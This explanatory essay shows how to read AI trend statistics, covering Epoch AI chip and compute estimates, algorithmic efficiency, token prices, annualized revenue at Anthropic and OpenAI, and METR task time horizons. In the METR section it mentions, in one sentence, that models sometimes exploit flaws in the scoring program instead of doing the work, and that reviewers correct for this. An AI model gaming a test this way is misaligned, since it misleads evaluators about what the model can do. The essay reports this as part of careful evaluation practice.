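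Training compute is the computation one developer's chips perform over a few weeks or months to train a model. The supply of chips is a separate quantity, which can be measured as a flow (sales per quarter) or a stock (all the chips in existence).

Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts Google's TPUv7 as 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can perform about 2.3 times as many basic 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The estimates cover the five largest chip designers and include all delivered chips, even those not yet switched on or since retired. For most of the estimates, the upper end of the 90% interval is about twice the lower end.

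Epoch AI's 3.3x figure is the annual growth rate of a flow, the number of H100-equivalents sold each quarter. It is easy to misread as the growth rate of a stock because Epoch AI wrote in early 2026 that "total available computing capacity" had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The 2.5x figure is also the growth rate of a flow. It comes from a finding by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists for October 29, 2026, under the clearer title "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months".

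The two figures differ mainly because their fitting windows start at different times. The entries in Epoch AI's early-2026 data add up to sales of about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2022, 91,000 in the last quarter of that year and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. (The 2022 totals cover only Nvidia's chips and, in the last quarter, some of Google's.) Sales were nearly flat through much of 2022 and then rose almost sixfold in a year. That jump falls within a window that opens in 2022 but before one that opens in 2024. The 2.5x figure is the better guide to the current pace. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not yet recorded any sales of them.

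When sales growth slows, the stock of chips keeps growing quickly for a while. The series below extends the sales from the earlier example with two years of flat sales and shows the total number of chips in existence, starting from none.

| Year | Sold during the year | Growth in sales | In existence at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 600 | 6x | 700 | 7x |
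| 3 | 1,500 | 2.5x | 2,200 | 3.1x |
| 4 | 3,750 | 2.5x | 5,950 | 2.7x |
| 5 | 3,750 | 1x | 9,700 | 1.6x |
| 6 | 3,750 | 1x | 13,450 | 1.4x |

Each year the stock grows by a factor of one plus that year's sales divided by the stock at the start of the year. In year three that is 1 + 1,500/700, or 3.1x. This is well above the 2.5x growth in sales because year three's sales are large compared with everything sold before. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth would fall toward 2.5x. When sales stop growing in year five, the stock still grows by more than half.

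The real figures for 2025 look like year three or four of this series. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year while newly installed compute grew 2.7x. The size of the stock also depends on whether it includes chips that have been bought but aren't yet running. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

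Epoch AI's older estimate of a true stock, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, shows slower growth of 2.3x a year since 2019, though it covers a longer period and only one designer. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single data center has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, but that record does not measure world supply.

The gap between these rates limits how long the fastest can last. If the largest training runs grow 5x a year and the world's chips only 3x, the largest runs must use a growing share of the chips or occupy them for longer. Developers' shares are rising. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, growth of roughly 4x a year. Epoch AI puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start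 at 20% and keep growing 4x a year while the world's stock triples annually, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that they could grow no faster than the supply of chips.

The number of operations a chip can theoretically perform is also a poor measure of the work it can do. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6x.

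### Splitting growth into more chips, better chips and longer runs

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Because the logarithms of multiplied factors add, each factor's share of the growth in compute is the logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

Epoch AI puts annual growth since 2018 at 1.69x for the number of chips, 1.41x for chip speed and 1.53x for run length. At those rates, longer runs account for log 1.53 ÷ (log 1.69 + log 1.41 + log 1.53), or 33%, of the growth in computing power. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and that training time had contributed about a third of total growth since 2018. Comparing 1.4x with the usual 5x gives a share of only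 21%.

| Calculation | Share from longer runs |
|---|---|
| log 1.4 ÷ log 5 | 21% |
| log 1.53 ÷ log 5 | 26% |
| log 1.53 ÷ log 4.17 | 30% |
| log 1.53 ÷ (log 1.69 + log 1.41 + log 1.53) | 33% |

Each row corrects one mismatch. The 1.4x is for the five largest language models since 2020, while the 1.53x is for the ten largest models of any kind since 2018. The 5x is also for language models, whereas the wider group's compute grew 4.17x. Epoch AI calculated the share using 3.6x, the product of the three parts, rather than 4.17x. "A third" is therefore correct for the broader group since 2018, as a share of the growth that the three parts explain. For language models since 2020, the share is closer to a fifth.

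The difference matters because Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer. Chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later. On current trends, frontier runs reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth falls from 5x a year to 3.6x (5 ÷ 1.4), and compute doubles every 6.5 months. A reader who instead removes a third of the growth gets 2.9x and a doubling every 7.8 months. Developers could offset the slowdown by using more chips.

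Each factor's share of the growth depends on which models and dates are included. For the top five models since 2018, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth, compared with 40% for the top ten. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from about 1.4x to 1.6x a year.

The same method can separate spending from prices. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard update estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. Their product is 5.2x, close to the 5x for training compute, and spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in logarithms. The two estimates cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck.

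### Effective compute

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer calculations. Analysts often count this improvement as if it were extra computing power. If a new method needs a third of the calculations, a 10^25 FLOP training run that uses it is equivalent to a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run with the old method. Training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain is called effective compute.

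The gain is much harder to estimate than training compute. The standard figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted equations to data on hundreds of language models, relating performance to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data, with a term that lets efficiency improve over time. It estimated a gain of about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023, or roughly 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's later work uses 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x.

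Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or about 10x a year combined. He also allowed for "unhobbling", meaning changes such as access to tools that make a trained model more useful. From this he expected a jump between 2023 and 2027 about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

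Adding orders of magnitude this way is correct for past growth, as long as each gain is counted once. Using the sum as a forecast also assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most features saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7x improvement over an LSTM, the standard type of network before 2017. The measured improvement with everything combined was only 7.9x, because the features overlap and multiplying their separate gains counts some of the benefit more than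 once. They estimate that all the innovations they tested or found in other papers give less than 100x at small scale, far short of 22,000x.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77x. At 2023 levels, they attribute 352x to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and another 3.7x to the discovery that developers had been training models on too little data for their size. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes make up 88% of the 3,360x gain that they can account for.

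These results make it misleading to treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of growth. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one increases 1.6x with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 5x a year, the design's measured efficiency rises about 1.4x a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. If compute growth falls to 2.5x, the efficiency gain falls to about 1.2x. A forecaster who assumes slower compute growth but leaves the algorithmic trend unchanged will therefore predict too much progress.

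The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The invented design improves every year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with itself. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the analyst names the older algorithm used as the reference.

The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues also has a large gap, because their models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and their figures for 2023 extend small-scale trends over many orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues also checked whether newer methods gain more at larger scale, and found the effect negligible in their historical data. But compute and release date rise together in those data, which makes it hard to separate progress that comes with time from progress that comes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill arguing that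 correcting for this kind of bias could cut the 22,000x estimate by about a factor of ten. The controlled experiments are better evidence that efficiency depends on scale, but the exact size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Even if the two rates were independent, multiplying them would widen the range. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5x a year (4x to 6x) and algorithms improve 3x a year (2x to 6x), so the central estimate for effective compute is 15x a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives 8x and the two high ends 36x, but that range is too wide because independent errors would rarely both be extreme in the same direction. Combining the errors in logarithms, as the square root of the sum of their squares, gives about 9x to 31x.

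Over four years, the central rate of 15x a year multiplies effective compute by about 50,000. A forecast that gives only this rate omits the range, which runs from about 8,000 to about 890,000, a more than hundredfold difference. Most of that spread comes from the algorithmic estimate. If efficiency depends on scale, slower compute growth would also mean slower algorithmic growth, so the errors wouldn't be independent and the true range would be closer to the wider range.

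### Falling prices

A single figure for falling AI prices can cover an even wider range of rates. Companies usually charge for a model by the token, a fragment of text. Epoch AI set performance levels on six tests, such as GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, and tracked the price of models that reached each level. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

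Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell 40x a year. That price was $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, a 312-fold fall in 21 months, or about 27x a year. Epoch AI's figure is about 50% higher because it comes from a line fitted through all the prices in between.

The slowest and fastest price declines in Epoch AI's data both come from short series. Based on fitted prices, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test fell most slowly, at about 9x a year over 18 months. The price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell fastest. That series covers four models over seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted line fell 53-fold, or about 900x a year, but no price in the data fell 900-fold in a year. For that rate to hold for twelve months,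 GPT-4o's level of performance would have had to cost less than one cent by May 2025. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not persist.

Other measures give much smaller numbers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study of the "cost of pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer. It fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on a general mathematics test but only 3.23 a year on a harder competition. Unlike a price per token, this cost reflects how many tokens a model uses and how often it fails.

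Du (2026) grouped models by market tier in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Token prices fell about 600-fold overall between 2020 and 2026. Economy models halved in price every 1.10 years, a fall of only 1.9x a year, and mid-tier models every 1.55 years, or 1.6x a year. Flagship prices followed almost no steady trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as models without reasoning. These rates are far below Epoch AI's, partly because the models in a tier improve over time. Today's economy model is much better than the one from 2023, and the tier's price trend doesn't account for that improvement.

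The steep price declines therefore apply to a buyer who wants the same performance as last year and switches to the cheapest model that offers it, while someone who always uses the newest flagship model may see no decline.

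## What does an annualized figure tell a reader?

Writers use the word "annualized" for two calculations. One multiplies the latest level by the number of periods in a year, so a company that took in $10 million last month has run-rate revenue of $120 million. The other compounds growth. If that $10 million was 10% more than the month before, twelve months of the same growth would multiply monthly revenue by 1.1^12, or about 3.1. In general, the multiple is g^n, where g is the latest level divided by the one before and n is the number of periods in a year.

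An error in one month's figure distorts the yearly growth multiple much more than the run rate. Suppose last month's figure was 5% too high because a customer paid early. The run rate would also be 5% too high, but monthly growth would come out at 15.5% instead of 10%, and the yearly multiple at 5.6x instead of 3.1x.

### Three growth rates from one filing

On November 2, 2026, the developer of the Claude models published its third-quarter results in Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. Revenue was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Three growth rates follow from the company's results:

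| Comparison | Growth | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 with third quarter of 2025 | 12x | 12x |
| Third quarter of 2026 with second quarter | 47% | 4.7x (1.47^4) |
| Second quarter of 2026 with first quarter | 144% | 35x (2.44^4) |

The 12x covers a full year, so it needs no annualizing. Revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, so it grew 3.4x over two quarters, then 2.44x in the next quarter and 1.47x in the one after. The 12x includes several months of very fast growth that had ended by the summer, while the 4.7x annualizes only the latest and slowest quarter.

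According to Nolan's headline, growth had slowed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) covered the same filing. Both headlines were accurate, but someone who read only the first would have a very different idea of the company from someone who read only the second.

The 35x annualized figure was a poor guide even to the next three months. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought third-quarter revenue to $28 billion.

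An earlier annualized figure caused more confusion. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a developer conference that the company had planned for growth of 10x a year "and yet we saw 80x", as VentureBeat reported. He was compounding the first quarter's growth over a year. Revenue had roughly tripled in that quarter, and tripling four times gives 81-fold growth. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explained that the figure was annualized, but its headline did not. Eighty-fold growth in one quarter would have taken Anthropic's run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion.

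Amodei blamed the gap between 10x and 80x for the company's shortage of computing power. Growth of 10x a year is about 1.8x a quarter, and 80x a year is about 3x a quarter, so revenue at the end of the quarter was about 1.7 times what the company had planned for. That is a large miss, but much smaller than the eightfold gap between the annualized rates.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI calculate run-rate revenue

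OpenAI and Anthropic both annualize about four weeks of sales. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the results. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters column that attributes this formula to an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

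The two multipliers suit the two kinds of income. Subscribers pay monthly, so they make twelve payments a year. Usage varies from day to day, and a 28-day period always contains four of each weekday, while calendar months differ in length by up to 11%.

The choice of period matters when sales are rising quickly. gmt8press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (March 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $25 billion based on four weeks of revenue, but around $30 billion based on the peak week alone. The article gives the multiplier for the four-week figure as 12 rather than 13, which would leave four weeks out of the year and lower the result by 8%.

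A single customer can also change the total substantially. In another post, Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous consultant's account of a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits. Multiplied by 12, that accidental spending adds $6 billion to the run rate, or 13% of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced in May 2026.

### The dispute over cloud sales

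Customers can buy Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Anthropic books the full price as revenue and lists the provider's share as a cost. For sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI books only the 20% it receives, according to The Decoder. The two methods give the same profit but different revenue, so a $100 sale through Azure adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while a $100 sale of Claude through a cloud provider adds $100 to Anthropic's.

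US accounting rules allow both methods. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains that the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

The difference became a public dispute in April 2026, when journalists obtained an internal memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer. According to The Decoder, she estimated that about $8 billion, or 27%, of Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was overstatement. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances later told Axios that reporting net of the providers' shares would lower its revenue by only 6–10%. Both estimates come from people with an interest in the answer. If Dresser's figure counts only the cloud providers'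 shares, it implies very large commissions. For example, if half of Anthropic's sales went through the cloud providers, they would have to keep more than half the price of those sales.

OpenAI then gave investors a figure calculated Anthropic's way. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of July and was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the company had "grossed up" the number to match its rival's accounting, and that OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion. Growth of 70% to $70 billion implies a starting point of about $41 billion, which is close to the figure OpenAI gave in August using its usual method. Part of the 70% may therefore reflect the change of method rather than new sales.

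The method also affects how far apart the two companies look. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, close to OpenAI's $70 billion. On a net basis, Anthropic's figure would be $61–64 billion if the 6–10% estimate is right, compared with $50 billion for OpenAI.

OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A reader who remembered only the September headline would think the run rate had fallen by $20 billion.

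### Run rates and the revenue companies later booked

Anthropic's filing lets readers check the run rates the company had announced or given to investors. Willison's post lists the run rates up to May, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn* gives the figure for July.

| Quarter of 2026 | Run rates during or near the quarter | Booked revenue | Booked revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
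| First | $9 billion at the start, $14 billion in February, $30 billion just after the end | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| Second | $30 billion in early April, $47 billion in May | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| Third | $65 billion at the end of July | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

The booked revenue fits the run rates well, which is good evidence that some commentators were wrong to dismiss the run rates because they came from Anthropic. This agreement does not settle the dispute over cloud sales, because the company uses the same gross accounting for both figures.

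The last row also shows that revenue growth had slowed by September. Three months at the July pace would have brought in a little over $16 billion, and Anthropic booked $17 billion, so its average daily sales in August and September can have been only about 5% higher than in July. The 47% growth rate compares one quarter's average with the previous quarter's, so most of it came from growth that had happened by July. Compounding it to 4.7x a year greatly overstates how fast revenue was growing by September.

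A run rate is also a poor substitute for a year's revenue. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of m each year, revenue over the past twelve months is (m − 1) ÷ (m × ln m) times the current run rate, where ln is the natural logarithm. Revenue over the next twelve months will be (m − 1) ÷ ln m times the current run rate. For a company whose revenue doubles every year, those factors are 0.72 and 1.44. For one whose revenue grows 10x a year, they are 0.39 and 3.9.

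Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion. It had booked nearly $4.6 billion in revenue that year, and it booked about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The run rate was about twice the revenue for 2025 and about a quarter of the revenue for the next nine months, so a reader who took it as annual revenue would have overestimated 2025 and underestimated 2026.

### Why US GDP appeared to fall by a third

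Government statisticians annualize too. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes both the level and the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, at annual rates. In its first estimate for the second quarter of 2020, the level was a run rate of $19.4 trillion, although the country had produced about $4.9 trillion of goods and services in those three months. The growth rate, after adjusting for inflation, was −32.9%, which is one quarter's change compounded over four.

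Germany's statistics office published its own first estimate on the same day, July 30, 2020. It reported a fall of 10.1%, without annualizing. Many readers would have concluded that the American economy had shrunk three times as much, but the German fall was slightly larger:

| Country | Change over the quarter | Change at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −9.5% | −32.9% |
| Germany | −10.1% | −34.7% |

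The BEA uses annual rates because they make it easy to compare growth over periods of different lengths, such as a quarter, a full year or a three-year expansion. In ordinary times this works well, because quarterly growth is small and changes slowly. An economy that grows 0.5% in a quarter is growing at an annual rate of about 2%, which is usually close to its growth for the whole year.

That assumption failed in 2020. Nobody expected lockdowns to cut output by another tenth in each of the next three quarters, and the economy began to recover within months. The BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 33.1%. By then it had revised the second-quarter fall to 31.4%, so the two numbers looked like a complete recovery. The actual quarterly changes were a fall of 9.0% and a rise of 7.4%, which left output about 2% below its first-quarter level. Output in the first quarter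 was already lower than at the end of 2019.

### When annualizing helps and when it misleads

AI companies report revenue at irregular intervals, so the BEA's argument for annual rates also applies to them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, adds the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. Between the start of 2026 and August, it grew 3.5x, from $30 billion to $105 billion. That took only about seven and a half months, and the same pace for twelve months would give 7.5x. Without annualizing, 3.5x would look like a slowdown from 4.7x.

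The 7.5x is also an average over a period in which the growth rate changed. You and Bye note that the combined run rate was around $55 billion at the end of March. Growth from $30 billion to $55 billion in three months is about 11x a year, and growth from $55 billion to $105 billion in the next four is about 7x. They warn against taking such calculations literally, because the dates and amounts behind them are uncertain. The fast pace did not last through the autumn, as OpenAI's run rate did not grow between September and November.

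An annualized growth rate means less when it is calculated from a shorter period. The gmt8press article reported that Anthropic's run rate had risen 36% in two weeks. Compounded over the 26 two-week periods in a year, that is roughly 3,000x, enough to take a $19 billion run rate to $57 trillion, about half the size of the world economy. The 36% figure is useful information about two weeks in early 2026, but annualizing it adds nothing to that.

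Seasonal patterns are harder to spot because AI companies have only a few years of sales, and those sales are growing very fast. The BEA uses decades of data to remove such patterns from GDP before annualizing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, speculated in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that subscriptions dip in summer, outside the academic year, but he had no data. If the season had lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 5%, its underlying growth over the previous quarter would have been 55% rather than 47%, or 5.7x a year rather than 4.7x. Comparing the quarter with the same quarter of 2025 avoids most of this problem because both cover the summer, but that comparison responds slowly when growth changes.

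## What does a task time horizon measure?

Revenue is measured in dollars and training compute in calculations, but ability has no unit of its own. METR's time horizon measures it by the time that skilled professionals need to complete a task. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take those professionals two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

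### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts by choosing a suite of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026. This version has 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task might ask for a working function or a trained classifier, and each one comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. The tasks take people anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours.

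METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, working from the same instructions as the models. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, rather than the arithmetic mean of two and a half. METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. These gaps are concentrated among the hardest tasks, and METR has usable timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

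Each model then attempts every task six times, with access to tools and a limit on time and text. Reviewers look for runs where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, and they correct the scores. Testing one model usually takes at least a week or two, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates success to human time:

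log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. On a one-minute task the log-odds are a, and each doubling of task length lowers them by b. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so a = b log₂(t) and the horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

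Suppose that an invented model's results give a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same curve predicts its success on tasks of any other length:

| Human time of the task | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.20 | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 1.86 | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 1.38 | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.54 | 37% |
| 16 hours | −1.74 | 15% |

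METR doesn't use the model's release date in this calculation. It adds dates only when it plots the horizons, so the exponential trend on its chart comes from the data, not the method.

A model may reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, with the success probabilities given by the curve, this would have happened about 60% of the time. A model's horizon therefore depends largely on which tasks are in the suite, and repeated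 attempts at a task add less information than independent ones would.

### The 80% horizon

The curve gives a horizon for any success rate q, with the formula t = 2^((a − log(q/(1 − q)))/b). At 80%, the odds q/(1 − q) are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39, so the invented model's horizon drops from 128 minutes to 26.

Real models show similar gaps. Epoch AI notes that the best model in METR's original paper had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that tracks METR's results.

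METR finds that the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so a stricter standard lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope much. If horizons double every 131 days, a fivefold gap between the two is 2.3 doublings, so models reach a given task length at an 80% success rate about ten months after they reach it at 50%.

The 50% and 80% horizons are both calculated from the same two numbers, a and b, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure. An improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. If the invented model's curve changed to a = 3.65 and b = 0.5, its 50% horizon would rise from 128 minutes to 158, while its 80% horizon would fall from 26 minutes to 23. In a note on the method's limits, METR recommends using a more flexible curve to measure high success rates if the set of tasks is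 large enough.

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, and almost none of them could have errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Epoch AI extended the fitted curve to 99% and estimated a horizon of less than a minute for a model with a one-hour horizon at 50%.

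Epoch AI points out that METR's professionals succeeded on only about half of their attempts at one-hour tasks. That is weak support for treating 50% as a fair standard for a model. Many of the professionals failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or moved on to something else, which tells us little about how hard the tasks were.

### How precise the figures are

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over twenty, came from the original suite of 170 tasks. Version 1.1 of the suite, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, raised the estimate by about half an hour, to 5 hours 20 minutes. The interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

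The interval widened again with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out at about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, that more of them rely on guessed human times, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in it. The 50% point then depends on a handful of failed tasks, and it moves a long way when a resample leaves a few of them out. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

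A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks and testing software. When METR moved to version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. In a separate comparison on the original tasks, METR measured GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes with its old testing software and 6.0 minutes with the new. METR's note advises readers to ignore a lead of 10% or 20% between two models, even though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates.

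### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) reports results on an enlarged task suite. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week and its doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and curve used. A working week is about 40 hours, well past the point where METR considered the old suite unreliable. The headline omits the success rate, which is 50% in METR's main figures.

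With the longer range, the horizon depends more on experts' guesses about how long the tasks would take people. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, compared with 29% in version 1.1. Timing several professionals on week-long tasks would be slow and expensive.

### Common misreadings

METR has worked hard to correct misreadings of its chart. The corrections below come from its results page and its note on limitations.

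| Misreading | METR's correction |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for that long | Human time measures how hard the task is. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete |
| It can do anything a person can do in that time | The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields |
| An eight-hour horizon means AI can do any job | Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't score |
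| People can safely delegate any shorter task | Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |
| Solving 1,000 one-hour problems is a 1,000-hour task | It is a one-hour task done 1,000 times |

The people METR timed had little or no background on the tasks, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A two-hour task in the suite might take someone who already knows the project much less time. The need for background knowledge also explains why short tasks at work can remain hard to automate. Epoch AI gives the example of replying to an email about a possible job. The reply takes a few minutes to write, but the model has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free.

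A seven-month doubling time means that the time people need for the tasks doubles every seven months, not that AI becomes twice as good. According to METR's note, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A model with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Whether each doubling is an equal gain in ability is a separate question.

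### Other kinds of work

A horizon measured on software tasks can be badly wrong for other work. METR applied the same method to other fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but those for visual computer use, where a model reads a screen and clicks on it, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. In its note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

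A time horizon measured in a single field can mislead. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, that applies the same approach to chess and gives computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time, but nobody would now take those computers' skill at chess as a guide to their other abilities.

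In some fields human time barely predicts whether a model will succeed, which is a more serious problem than a short horizon. METR found only a weak relationship in video understanding and questioned whether the horizon was a sound measure there. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming tasks, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. METR's note does not explain this result. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 paper by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

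The horizon becomes unreliable when success hardly changes with task length, because b is then close to zero and dividing by it turns small differences in a into large differences in the horizon. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the 50% horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. If a rises to 0.5, the horizon becomes 2^10 minutes, or about 17 hours, although the predicted success rate on 64-minute tasks rises only from 50% to 55%. The same rise in a would lengthen the earlier model's horizon, with b = 0.6, by only 26%.

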